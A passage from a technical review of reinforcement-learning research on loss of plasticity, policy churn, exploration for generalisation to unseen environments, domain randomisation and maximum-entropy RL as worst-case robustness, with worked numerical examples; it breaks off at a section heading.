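Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps replacing the least useful units. It tracks the usefulness of each hidden unit $i$ with a running average:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights, and $\eta$ is slightly below 1. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if later layers ignore it. At each step, the algorithm selects a tiny fraction of the lowest-scoring units, skipping any that are too new to have proved themselves. It gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. With a replacement rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, a layer of 500 units gets a new unit about every 20 steps. In the experiments of Dohare and colleagues, only methods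 that kept adding variety to the network in this way maintained plasticity indefinitely.

Loss of plasticity seems to matter more in some changing environments than in others. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that continual backpropagation generally did no better than TD3, the standard algorithm it was added to, on simulated robots in environments that evolved continually. The paper attributes this to the agents needing more stable learning rather than more plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that earlier research relied on artificially abrupt changes. It finds, in theory and in experiments, that networks can keep their plasticity when the environment changes gradually. Even when tasks change abruptly, blending one into the next during training reduces the loss of plasticity.

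Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *SingularClip* (2026) reviews explanations based on shifting learning targets and others based on a loss of directions in which the network can usefully change. The proposed remedies also vary, and include penalties that keep the network's outputs near their initial values. A simpler option is to normalise the signals inside each layer. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) evaluates this alongside continual backpropagation for robots that learn from each observation as it arrives. The units in that paper saturate at high or low values instead of going dead at zero, so its version of continual backpropagation favours units that still have room to change.

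An agent can have variety in its weights without variety in its actions, and vice versa. In continual backpropagation, a new unit has outgoing weights of zero, so at first it gives the learning rule a new unit to train but doesn't affect the agent's actions or gather information about the world. An agent whose network is full of dead units can still choose actions at random, but it would learn little from the varied experience it collects. NoisyNets varies both weights and actions, which may be why it did well in the 2024 comparison, but the experimenters did not measure plasticity separately.

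### Policy churn as accidental exploration

Changes in weights can also produce exploration that nobody designed. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the preferred action changes as agents such as DQN learn Atari games. After a single update, it changed in about 10 per cent of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000. Over a full training run, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. The churn continues after performance has levelled off, at about 5 per cent of states per update in Pong.

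Churn arises because each update to a neural network is noisy and affects its estimates in every state. When two actions have similar estimated values, a small disturbance can reverse their order. Churn was much lower when the experimenters trained only a linear function.

To test whether churn helps agents explore, Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions of epsilon-greedy after the first 2 per cent of training. In many games the agents still did well. The researchers then also made the agents act on an old copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, which removed most of the churn from behaviour, and performance collapsed in most games. An agent that appears only to exploit may therefore depend on exploration its designer has not noticed, and a change that makes learning more stable could remove that exploration.

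Schaul and colleagues did not change the games during training, so we don't know how much an agent's recovery benefits from churn. Churn probably favours actions that the agent already rates as nearly the best. It could reveal that one of these has become slightly better, but it is unlikely to make the agent retry an action with a much lower estimate. DQN presumably churned in Steinparz and colleagues' experiments too, but it did not recover until they restarted its exploration and shrank its replay buffer.

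### Simpler policies lose less at a switch

An agent will have less to recover from if its policy never depended heavily on the details of one environment. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by penalising policy complexity, which they define as the mutual information between states and actions:

$$I(A;S) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

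Here $H(A)$ is the entropy of the agent's actions overall, and $H(A \mid S)$ is its average policy entropy within a state. Complexity is high when the agent acts very differently in different states. An agent that always moves right has zero complexity, even though its behaviour is deterministic. The penalty therefore discourages dependence on the state and, unlike an entropy bonus, does not always encourage randomness.

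At each step, the agent's reward falls by $\beta[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log p(a)]$, where $p(a)$ is how often it has recently taken action $a$ in any state. This penalty is larger for an action that the agent reserves for a particular square than for one it uses everywhere. Wu and Sims trained agents on two small grid tasks, one with holes in a frozen lake and one beside a cliff. In each task, an agent faced 20 maps in turn, with 100 episodes on each, and the hazards moved from map to map. They tried 51 values of $\beta$ between 0 and 5, with 50 runs for each.

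With little or no penalty, performance fell sharply at each switch, because the agents had learned where the hazards were on the previous map. Heavier penalties made the drop smaller but also lowered the return that agents eventually reached on each map, and this loss grew steadily with $\beta$. Agents with heavier penalties therefore appear more robust partly because they were performing worse before the switch. Under the heaviest penalties, some agents scored higher just after a switch than just before it, but Wu and Sims attribute this to slow learning that was still under way, not to useful transfer.

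Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on how often the environment changes. An agent without the penalty loses more when the map changes but then earns more per episode, so the longer each map lasts, the more time the agent has to make up that loss.

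## Exploration in training and performance in unseen environments

Designers often freeze an agent's policy before deploying it, so the agent has to rely on what it learned in training.

An agent following the best policy for its training environment usually visits only a small share of the possible states. It can earn the maximum training reward while knowing nothing about the rest. In a slightly different environment, it may start in one of those other states or reach one by mistake. Exploring states that are not useful for the training task may therefore help it in a new environment.

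### Two agents on a five-by-five grid

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this on a 5×5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, and the goal is at the other end of the same edge. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, and every other step gives −0.04. At test time, the agent starts in the corner farthest from the goal, and nothing else changes. The best training route takes four moves and has a return of 1.88, while the best test route takes eight moves and has a return of 1.72. An agent that doesn't reach the goal within the 250-step limit gets −10.

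Both agents used Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each square and updates it one step at a time. One explored by epsilon-greedy, and the other used the optimistic rule from bandit problems, with a separate count for each action in each square. Jiang and colleagues tried ten settings for each method, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes per setting, and kept the setting with the best test result. During tests, the agents always took the action with the highest estimated value.

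Both agents soon mastered the training task. The count-based agent, which gets a bonus for moves it has rarely tried, also reliably found the best route from the new corner. The epsilon-greedy agent did much worse there on average, and its results varied greatly between runs. It did best at $\varepsilon = 0.9$, which makes nearly every move random, but still did worse than the count-based agent.

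The epsilon-greedy Q-learning agent probably failed partly because it learned slowly from the squares it had visited, not only because it lacked experience of others. With the same exploration, Sarsa(λ), a learning rule that passes information about a reward back along the whole path, did better than Q-learning but still worse than the count-based agent.

In a second test, on a seven-by-seven grid, the start and goal stayed the same, but at each step there was now a 40 per cent chance that wind would blow the agent two squares off course. The count-based agent again did best, although all the agents' results became worse and more variable. By exploring without wind, an agent could learn how to reach the goal from the squares where the wind might blow it, but not how to choose a different route because of the wind.

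### How coverage enters the guarantees

In theoretical guarantees, poor coverage multiplies the amount of training an agent needs. Jiang and colleagues cite a result by Li and colleagues that, for Q-learning in a finite MDP, the number of steps needed to estimate every value accurately grows as $1/\mu_{\min}$. Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of time the exploring policy spends on the combination of state and action it visits least. The grid has 100 combinations of square and move, so even exploration would make $\mu_{\min}$ 1 per cent. A policy that tried its rarest combination once in 10,000 steps would need about a hundred times as much experience. The agent needs accurate values only near the training route if it has to master that route alone.

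Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of learning values first, have a similar guarantee. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, measure the mismatch between the states that training supplies and the states the agent will need:

$$D = \max_s \frac{d^*_\rho(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability that a training episode starts in state $s$, and $d^*_\rho(s)$ is the discounted share of time the best policy spends in $s$ when episodes start as they will at test time. The number of updates in the bound grows as $D^2$.

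On the five-by-five grid, training never starts in the test corner, so $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. If training episodes started anywhere on the grid with equal probability, $D$ would be at most 25. The agent may still succeed when $D$ is infinite, since it may reach the far corner by exploring. The bound also assumes that the agent can compute exact gradients and that transitions and rewards are the same at test time as in training.

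### Exploring where knowledge is missing

Visit counts are of little use in video games, where screens rarely repeat, so Jiang and colleagues developed Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), which directs the agent towards states where its epistemic uncertainty is high. They tested it mainly on Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. Agents train on 200 levels of a game and then play levels they have never seen.

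With many levels, uncertainty alone is a poor guide to what is worth exploring. Two levels can look the same at some moment and still lead to different scores, and further visits to that state will not remove this source of variation. To separate it from ignorance, EDE trains five output branches, or heads, on different samples of experience. Each head predicts a whole distribution of future reward, in the form of 200 quantiles, for every action. Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between heads about the same quantile:

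$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{ij} - \bar{\theta}_j\right)^2$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is head $i$'s estimate of quantile $j$, $\bar{\theta}_j$ is the average over heads, and there are $M$ heads and $N$ quantiles.

Suppose there are only two heads and two quantiles. If both heads predict that an action will return either 0 or 10, they agree, so the epistemic variance is 0 even though the outcome is very uncertain. If one head predicts exactly 2 and the other exactly 8, the epistemic variance is 9, and more data would help show which is right. The agent picks the action with the highest sum of estimated value and $\varphi\,\sigma_{\text{epi}}$. Its 64 parallel copies use different weights $\varphi$, from about 18 down to 0.5, so some keep exploring widely while others mostly exploit.

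EDE's median score on Procgen, adjusted for each game's scale, was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it extends. Removing either the epistemic bonus or the varied weights lowered the score. Two methods that explored according to total uncertainty, including noise, did worse than ordinary DQN.

A higher test score can also come from learning the training levels better. In BigFish, where a fish must eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones, EDE scored 27.5 on training levels and 22.1 on new ones, compared with 9.2 and 3.7 for PPO. Both agents lost about 5.5 points on new levels, so EDE's higher score on them came from having learned the game better. Jiang and colleagues recognise both explanations and point out that a small gap between training and test scores means little by itself, because a random policy would have no gap.

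They also tested EDE on Crafter, a survival game that scores agents on a wide range of abilities. Changing only the exploration method of Rainbow, an established agent, raised its score after a million steps from 4.3 to 11.7 per cent. Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so training and test worlds come from the same practically unlimited supply. The result therefore shows that exploration helps an agent learn across many worlds, but it does not test transfer from a limited training set.

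Epistemic uncertainty has also proved useful when agents face a new reward in a familiar environment. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) trained agents without a task so that the agents could later produce a policy for any reward. Agents that explored where their value estimates were most uncertain needed less data than those using other exploration methods.

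### States that training can never reach

Any agent in the grid experiment could have walked to the corner during training. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) call such states reachable, meaning that some policy has a non-zero chance of encountering them during training. An agent that learned the best action in every reachable state would perform perfectly from any reachable starting point, even if it had only memorised those actions. If the test states are unreachable, the agent cannot encounter them in training, however much it explores.

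Exploration can still help by breaking accidental associations. Weltevrede and colleagues give the example of a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre and four training tasks. Each task has its own background colour and starts at the end of a different arm. On the best routes, the colour perfectly predicts the right move, so an agent could learn "on this colour, go down". A PPO agent solved all four tasks but failed when the background had a new colour. An agent that also visits the other arms in each task finds that each colour goes with several correct moves, so it has to use its position instead.

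Weltevrede and colleagues' method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a phase of pure exploration, in which the agent ignores the task reward. This phase lasts a random number of steps, up to a fixed maximum. The agent then begins a normal episode from the state it has reached, and learns its task policy only from what happens afterwards. It does not explore this way at test time. In terms of Agarwal and colleagues' bound, the exploration phase spreads $\mu$ over more states, which can make $D$ smaller when the test states are reachable.

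The exploratory steps are discarded because they can teach the agent wrong values. An agent judges a move partly by the estimated value of the state that follows. If it seldom continues from that state as its own policy would, the estimate stays poor, and the error spreads to earlier moves. Starting a normal episode from the new state lets the agent learn how much reward its policy can get there.

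*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation in a grid of four connected rooms. Agents trained on 200 layouts and were tested on 200 others with new combinations of doorways and goal position, so no test state could be reached during training. Adding random moves to a DQN agent's stored experience slightly improved its test performance but made its value estimates less accurate. Explore-Go improved both test performance and accuracy.

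The researchers then compared Explore-Go with the part of EDE that gives parallel copies different exploration weights, using a count-based bonus. That agent explored more of the environment than Explore-Go, but its value estimates were much less accurate and it did worse on the new layouts. Simply increasing DQN's exploration bonus had a similar result. The comparison left out EDE's ensemble, so it doesn't establish how the full method would perform, but it does show that an agent can explore more and generalise less well.

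Explore-Go also improved the test performance of PPO, and of an agent that navigated a labyrinth in the game Doom from a first-person view. In Doom, agents with and without the exploration phase did about equally well in training, so better learning of the training task cannot easily explain the difference in test performance. Most of these tasks involve reaching a particular place or position, so it is unclear how far the benefit extends to other kinds of task.

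### Uncertainty about the environment itself

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain why a policy that is perfect in training can be a bad choice in a new environment. The agent trains in a limited number of environments, so its experience still fits many rules for how the world works. Even if it can see everything on the screen, it doesn't know which rule applies in a new environment. They treat the true environment as a hidden part of the state, which makes the task a partially observable MDP (POMDP). They call it an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part reflects the agent's ignorance.

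In one of their examples, an agent sees a picture and guesses its label until it is right. On training pictures, it can learn the answer and guess once. Suppose that, for a new picture, it should give three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it always guesses the most likely label, it will repeat the same wrong answer forever in 40 per cent of cases. An agent that remembers its failed guesses can try the labels from most to least likely, and needs 1.5 guesses on average. Without memory, its best strategy is to guess at random, choosing each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, which takes about 2.7 guesses on average. A policy that is best for every training picture can therefore be far from best when the agent is unsure, which is one argument for the randomness in entropy-regularised policies.

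In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) built on this idea with ExpGen, which uses a separate exploration policy when the agent is unsure. They first trained agents purely for high state entropy within each episode. This exploration skill carried over to new levels much better than reward-seeking did. With 200 training levels of the game Maze, the exploring agents scored 1.7 per cent lower on new levels than on training levels, while reward-seeking agents scored 38.8 per cent lower. In the platform game Jumper, the drops were 8.5 and 27.5 per cent respectively. They suggest that an agent can memorise the route to a reward, whereas thorough exploration requires behaviour that works in any maze, such as following a wall.

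Exploring well does not complete the task, so ExpGen also trains ten networks to seek reward. In a new level, the agent takes an action if enough of these networks agree on it. Otherwise, it follows the exploration policy for a random number of steps to try to reach a state where they agree again. Varying the number of steps prevents the agent from moving back and forth between two states forever. ExpGen solved 83 per cent of new levels in Maze and 74 per cent in Heist, where the agent must find keys to reach a gem. LEEP, an earlier method by Ghosh and colleagues that in effect picks among its networks at random when they disagree, solved 66 per cent in Maze and 45 per cent in Heist.

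ExpGen's success is evidence that exploring helps after deployment as well as in training, even though its parameters stay frozen during a test. When Zisselman and colleagues trained a single policy on a weighted sum of the exploration reward and the task reward, it did worse than ExpGen in Maze. They also warn that exploring during deployment is dangerous where a single wrong action can cause a disaster.

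### How the scores compare with random play

Test scores on Procgen are hard to interpret without knowing what an agent could score by chance. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) measured this for eight of the games by choosing every action at random. The table compares these scores with the results of Jiang and colleagues for PPO and EDE, and of Zisselman and colleagues for ExpGen combined with PPO. All are average scores on new levels. Because the test procedures differed, small gaps between scores mean little.

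| Game | PPO | EDE | ExpGen | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 22.1 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 13.3 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Miner | 8.4 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Heist | 2.5 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 3.4 | 8.3 | not measured |

EDE and ExpGen succeed in different games. EDE did worse than random play in Miner and Heist, apparently for different reasons. It scored only 1.1 on Miner's training levels, so it had hardly learned the game. In Heist it scored 7.2 in training, so it had learned those levels but not how to handle new ones. Jiang and colleagues note that both games, like Maze, require planning far ahead, and that methods based on learned values do poorly in them.

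Keshari found the same pattern with PPO. After 25 million steps on Heist, PPO averaged 6.94 on training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels it averaged 3.00, statistically indistinguishable from random play's 3.15. The longer training raised the training score without any measurable gain on new levels.

An agent's score in unseen environments also depends on how it chooses actions during the test. PPO learns a probability for each action, and an experimenter can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. In Miner, after 8 million training steps, the same networks scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most likely action. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most likely action can keep repeating a failing path, while random moves would eventually get it out. Keshari did not isolate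 this mechanism, but a follow-up check counted against one alternative explanation, that the agent had split its preference among buttons with the same effect. Comparisons of exploration methods can therefore depend on how random the policy is during testing.

### Demonstrations that include detours

If experience away from the best route helps, it should also help agents that learn by imitation. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) tests this by hiding some of the information about a task from the human experts who demonstrate it. The experts then have to explore, so their demonstrations are longer and include more searching. The paper reports that policies trained to copy these demonstrations coped better with new tasks than policies trained on fully informed experts, both in Procgen's Maze and Heist and on a real robot that inserted pegs into holes. The learning method was the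 same for both groups of policies, and only the experience differed.

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compared PPO with behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy given actions, on navigation in simulated buildings. PPO did better in buildings that neither agent had seen. With additional examples of optimal routes, the cloned policy matched PPO on a score that combines success with the directness of the path, but it still reached the goal much less often. This fits the idea that optimal routes contain too little information about recovering from mistakes. However, the two methods differ in how they learn as well as in what they experience, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

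### Variation that exploration cannot supply

During training, an agent can explore only its training environments. Suppose a warehouse robot trains on dry floors with a friction coefficient of 0.6. From a speed of 2 metres per second, it needs about 0.34 metres to stop. On a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2, it needs about 1.02 metres. Even if the robot tried every speed in every corridor during training, it would never experience a stop that long from 2 metres per second.

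In domain randomisation, the designer directly varies properties of a simulator, such as friction, mass or colour, from one training episode to the next, and trains the agent to do well on average. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018), Peng and colleagues used this method to train a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target. The resulting policy worked on a real arm without further training.

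Randomisation also has drawbacks. The designer needs a simulator that can vary the right properties, and has to guess which ones will change and by how much. If friction can be as low as 0.1, the robot needs about two metres to stop in the worst case. A policy that cannot detect how slippery the floor is may have to drive slowly even on a dry one. A policy with memory can infer the friction from its first braking distance. Peng and colleagues gave their agent a memory for a similar reason.

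Exploration doesn't require guessing how the environment will change. Jiang and colleagues point out that their agents needed no assumption about the type or size of the disturbance, and no access to a simulator that could produce it. Weltevrede and colleagues explain that domain randomisation creates additional, often unreachable, training environments, while exploration makes fuller use of those the agent already has. Only randomisation would help with the wet floor, but either method might help with a misleading background colour.

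Cobbe and colleagues found that in some Procgen games, agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. ExpGen's results in Maze and Heist show that better exploration can partly make up for having only 200 training levels. But in the same comparison, methods that train agents to ignore irrelevant features of the screen did far better than ExpGen in several other games. IDAAC, one of these methods, scored 18.5 in BigFish, compared with 6.0 for ExpGen with PPO. When Zisselman and colleagues combined ExpGen with IDAAC, the combined method kept IDAAC's score in BigFish and most of ExpGen's gains in Maze and Heist.

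### When training without noise works better

Adding variation in training can also make learning harder. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) tested two agents on noisy versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, one trained with the noise and one trained without it. The agent trained without noise often scored higher. The name comes from the idea that a tennis player might prepare for a windy match by learning the strokes indoors.

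Bono and colleagues created the noise by listing every state of a small version of each game, adding random numbers to the table of transition probabilities and rescaling the result. A ghost in Pac-Man could then occasionally jump to a square it could not normally reach. They used 60 variations, some with more meaningful changes, such as ghosts that teleport or an opposing paddle that follows the ball. Each agent learned for 1,000 episodes, and they averaged the scores of 500 agents. The effect appeared with two learning rules and two exploration methods, epsilon-greedy and one that favours actions with higher estimated values.

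The effect must depend on limited experience or imperfect learning, because the best possible policy for a noisy game is, by definition, at least as good in that game as any policy learned in the quiet one. Noise makes the consequences of each action harder to learn, and 1,000 episodes may be too few to find the best policy.

To look for an explanation, Bono and colleagues calculated the percentage of states and actions that only one agent in each pair had tried. This percentage was higher on average in games where the agent trained with noise won. When the two agents had explored much the same states, the agent trained without noise usually did as well or better. A likely reason is that an agent trained without noise does badly when noise takes it to states it has never seen, as in the argument for coverage.

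The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The measure shows how much the two agents' experience differed, but not which agent explored more, and Bono and colleagues did not vary exploration while holding the noise fixed. They report correlations of 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong between this difference and the reward gap, which they define as the quiet-trained agent's reward minus the noise-trained agent's. With that definition, a positive correlation would mean that differing experience favours the quiet-trained agent, the opposite of their group comparison. The main experiments used tables of values in small games, and they leave open how far the conclusions extend to deep reinforcement learning.

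## Policy randomness as protection against disturbances

No amount of exploration in training prepares an agent for a disturbance that its training environment cannot produce, but randomness in the finished policy may still limit the damage, as a coin toss between two roads does for the courier when one of them is blocked. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning trains an agent to spread its choices like this where doing so costs little. The agent maximises

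$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right]$$

where $H$ is the policy entropy and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. Because the agent collects this entropy bonus at every step, it also prefers states that will let it vary its actions later.

Suppose an agent can take a route with a return of 10 or one with a return of 9.5. If it maximises reward alone, it always takes the first. A maximum-entropy agent with a temperature of 1 takes the second route 38 per cent of the time, if we ignore any entropy bonus along the way. If the second route's return were only 5, it would take that route less than 1 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy agent therefore keeps several good routes in use within a single policy, whereas Cully and colleagues' robot stored its alternatives as separate controllers.

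*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) gives two reasons to want a random policy. The first is that it eventually tries everything, as the agent without memory had to do in Ghosh and colleagues' picture-guessing example. Eysenbach and Levine showed that a maximum-entropy agent learns the best strategy for such tasks, the square-root rule, if its reward for each option is half the logarithm of the probability that the option is right. The second reason is that a random policy is harder for an opponent to exploit than a predictable one, such as always choosing rock in rock-paper-scissors.

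Both benefits disappear if the agent stops sampling its actions. Eysenbach and Levine point out that in many papers, researchers train a maximum-entropy policy and then evaluate a deterministic version of it.

### Worst cases over a set of environments

A robust MDP makes "harder to exploit" precise. It replaces the single transition rule and reward function of an ordinary MDP with a collection of possible ones, called the robust set. The agent chooses a policy, an imagined adversary picks the member of the set that is worst for that policy, and the agent tries to make this worst case as good as possible:

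$$\max_\pi \min_{\tilde p \in \mathcal{P},\ \tilde r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ contains the altered dynamics and $\mathcal{R}$ the altered rewards. Domain randomisation optimises the average instead, so the resulting policy can perform terribly in a rare environment.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the maximum-entropy objective equals the worst-case expected reward over a particular set of altered reward functions. An agent that maximises one therefore maximises the other, without simulating an adversary. The set depends on the policy, because the adversary sees which actions the agent favours before choosing which rewards to cut.

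Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of this result that includes both the temperature and the adversary's budget $\epsilon$. For a single choice among $A$ actions, the adversary may pick any rewards $\tilde r$ that satisfy

$$\alpha \ln\left(\frac{1}{A}\sum_a e^{(r(a) - \tilde r(a))/\alpha}\right) \leq \epsilon$$

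The exponential makes large cuts expensive, and the adversary can pay for a cut to one action's reward partly by raising another's. The worst-case return of a policy, which Ashlag and colleagues call the robust return, is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \alpha H(\pi) - \alpha \ln A - \epsilon$$

### A worked example with two actions

Take two actions with rewards of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 and a budget of 0.5. The maximum-entropy policy chooses the first action with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) = 0.731$ and the second with probability 0.269. Its expected reward is $0.731 \times 2 + 0.269 \times 1 = 1.731$ and its entropy is 0.582. Since $\ln 2 = 0.693$, its worst-case return is

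$$1.731 + 0.582 - 0.693 - 0.5 = 1.12$$

A greedy policy always takes the first action. Its entropy is zero, so its worst-case return is $2 - 0.693 - 0.5 = 0.81$.

| Policy | Probability of the better action | Return with the original rewards | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| Maximum-entropy | 0.731 | 1.73 | 1.12 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The maximum-entropy policy earns 0.27 less than the greedy policy when the rewards are undisturbed, but 0.31 more in the worst case. The adversary's best move against the maximum-entropy policy is to cut the first reward from 2 to 1.12 and raise the second from 1 to 1.12. The greedy policy never collects the second reward, so the adversary can raise that reward without limit and without helping the agent. This frees nearly the whole budget to cut the first reward by almost 1.19.

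The ranking depends on the robust set. If the adversary could instead cut each reward by up to 0.5, independently of the other, the greedy policy would have the highest worst-case expected reward, at 1.50, compared with 1.23 for the maximum-entropy policy and 1.00 for the coin toss. Randomising gives no protection when every action can suffer the same loss at the same time.

Ashlag and colleagues showed that robust sets of this kind shrink as the temperature falls towards zero, until the adversary can only make these independent cuts. As the temperature rises, the sets grow until the only limit is on the average cut. In the two-action example, an adversary with only that limit could inflict unlimited losses on any policy except the coin toss, by making a huge cut to the action the agent prefers and an equal increase to the other.

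### The regulariser as an implicit adversary

A regulariser is a term that a designer adds to an objective to discourage extreme solutions, as the entropy bonus does here. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) describes training with such a term as a game against an adversary that changes the rewards. When the agent plays its best policy and the adversary responds with the worst rewards it can choose, every action is equally good. In the example, both actions are worth 1.12, so the agent has no reason to change its probabilities. This holds only if the policy is optimal for the regularised objective.

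Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the game with a grid where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water, until the agent is indifferent between all its moves.

They also explain why the $-\ln 2$ in the calculation matters. It comes from measuring how far the policy departs from a uniform reference policy, here the coin toss, instead of measuring entropy alone. This changes the guarantee but not the best policy. If we drop the $\ln 2$ and set the budget to zero, the supposedly worst rewards in the example are 2.31 for both actions. This is higher than either action's original reward, so the guarantee is of little use. With the reference and the same zero budget, the worst rewards are both 1.62, so the adversary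 takes 0.38 from the better action and adds 0.62 to the other. Designers can also use a non-uniform reference, such as an earlier version of a language model.

Eysenbach and Levine left out the reference and reached the puzzling conclusion that raising the temperature can make a policy robust to fewer reward functions. Brekelmans and colleagues included it and found that the set of reward functions the policy is robust to grows with the temperature. However, the guaranteed return falls as the set grows. In the two-action example with no extra budget, the guarantee is 1.62 at a temperature of 1 and 1.51 at a temperature of 10, and choosing between the actions by coin toss would earn most of that 1.51.

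### Changed dynamics

For changes in dynamics, such as a heavier object or a slippery floor, Eysenbach and Levine proved only a lower bound. It also requires the agent to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{T}\ln r(s_t, a_t) + H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The original reward must be positive. The second term is the entropy of the next state, so the agent receives more reward where the outcome of its action is already uncertain, which makes the agent harder for an adversary to exploit. If $\bar J(\pi)$ is the maximum-entropy objective with this reward and a temperature of 1, the worst-case return over the robust set is at least $T e^{\bar J(\pi)}$.

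The proof turns changes in dynamics into changes in reward. It starts with the logarithm of the return under altered dynamics $\tilde p$ and rewrites the return as an average over the training dynamics $p$, weighting each trajectory by the product of the ratios $\tilde p/p$ along it. Moving the logarithm inside the average splits that product into a sum with one term per step. Each term acts as an adjustment to that step's reward, so the result for rewards applies.

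The bound can be loose because the proof twice replaces the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 on half its steps and 9 on the rest. Its mean reward is 5 per step, but the bound without its entropy terms gives only $\sqrt{1 \times 9} = 3$.

The adversary has a budget for the whole episode, which it can spend on large changes in a few states or small changes in many. When actions are discrete, the budget is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy has a guarantee against larger changes. Eysenbach and Levine work out a case in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and action plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. States and actions range from −10 to 10. The adversary increases the noise to $\sqrt 2$ and shifts the next state by $\beta$, which it can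 do as long as

$$\frac{\beta^2}{2} + 5.65 \leq \epsilon$$

A budget of 7.65 therefore allows a shift of up to 2. The robust set excludes a shift without the extra noise, because that would need an infinite budget. It also excludes a solid wall across the agent's usual path, because the set's measure of change becomes infinite when a transition that was likely in training becomes impossible.

Calculating the pessimistic reward also requires knowing how random the dynamics are in each state, unless they are equally random everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that control engineers normally use different sets, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over those sets.

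### Obstacles, displaced targets and changed masses

Eysenbach and Levine tested some disturbances that these guarantees do not cover. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal on an empty table, then placed a barrier of three small blocks across the direct path. They trained the maximum-entropy agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard maximum-entropy algorithm. They report using the same code for the comparison agent, with the entropy weight reduced from 0.01 to 0.00001. The comparison agent had learned one route and almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy agent had learned many and often got around it.

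In another test with the puck, the experimenters left the table clear and moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Agents did well at every entropy weight when the puck stayed put, but only the agent with the largest weight coped with large displacements. A small entropy bonus may therefore improve learning without making the policy noticeably more robust.

In a peg-insertion task, Eysenbach and Levine used a search algorithm to find the most harmful way to move the hole. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only slightly. When it moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded. Neither could cope with larger shifts.

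They also compared maximum-entropy training with two robustness methods that train an agent against an explicit adversary. The test tasks changed the masses of simulated objects, and each result was averaged over five training runs, with 30 episodes per run. With a large entropy weight, maximum-entropy training did at least about as well as the two robustness methods, which are more complicated to run.

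A further experiment tested altered rewards on four simulated control tasks. Maximum-entropy and standard agents earned similar ordinary rewards, but only the maximum-entropy agents did well under the worst-case reward, which the experimenters calculated as $r - \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. This is weak evidence of practical robustness because the average of $-\ln \pi$ is the policy entropy, so the test score was the same objective that the maximum-entropy agents had been trained to maximise.

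### Why adding noise afterwards is different

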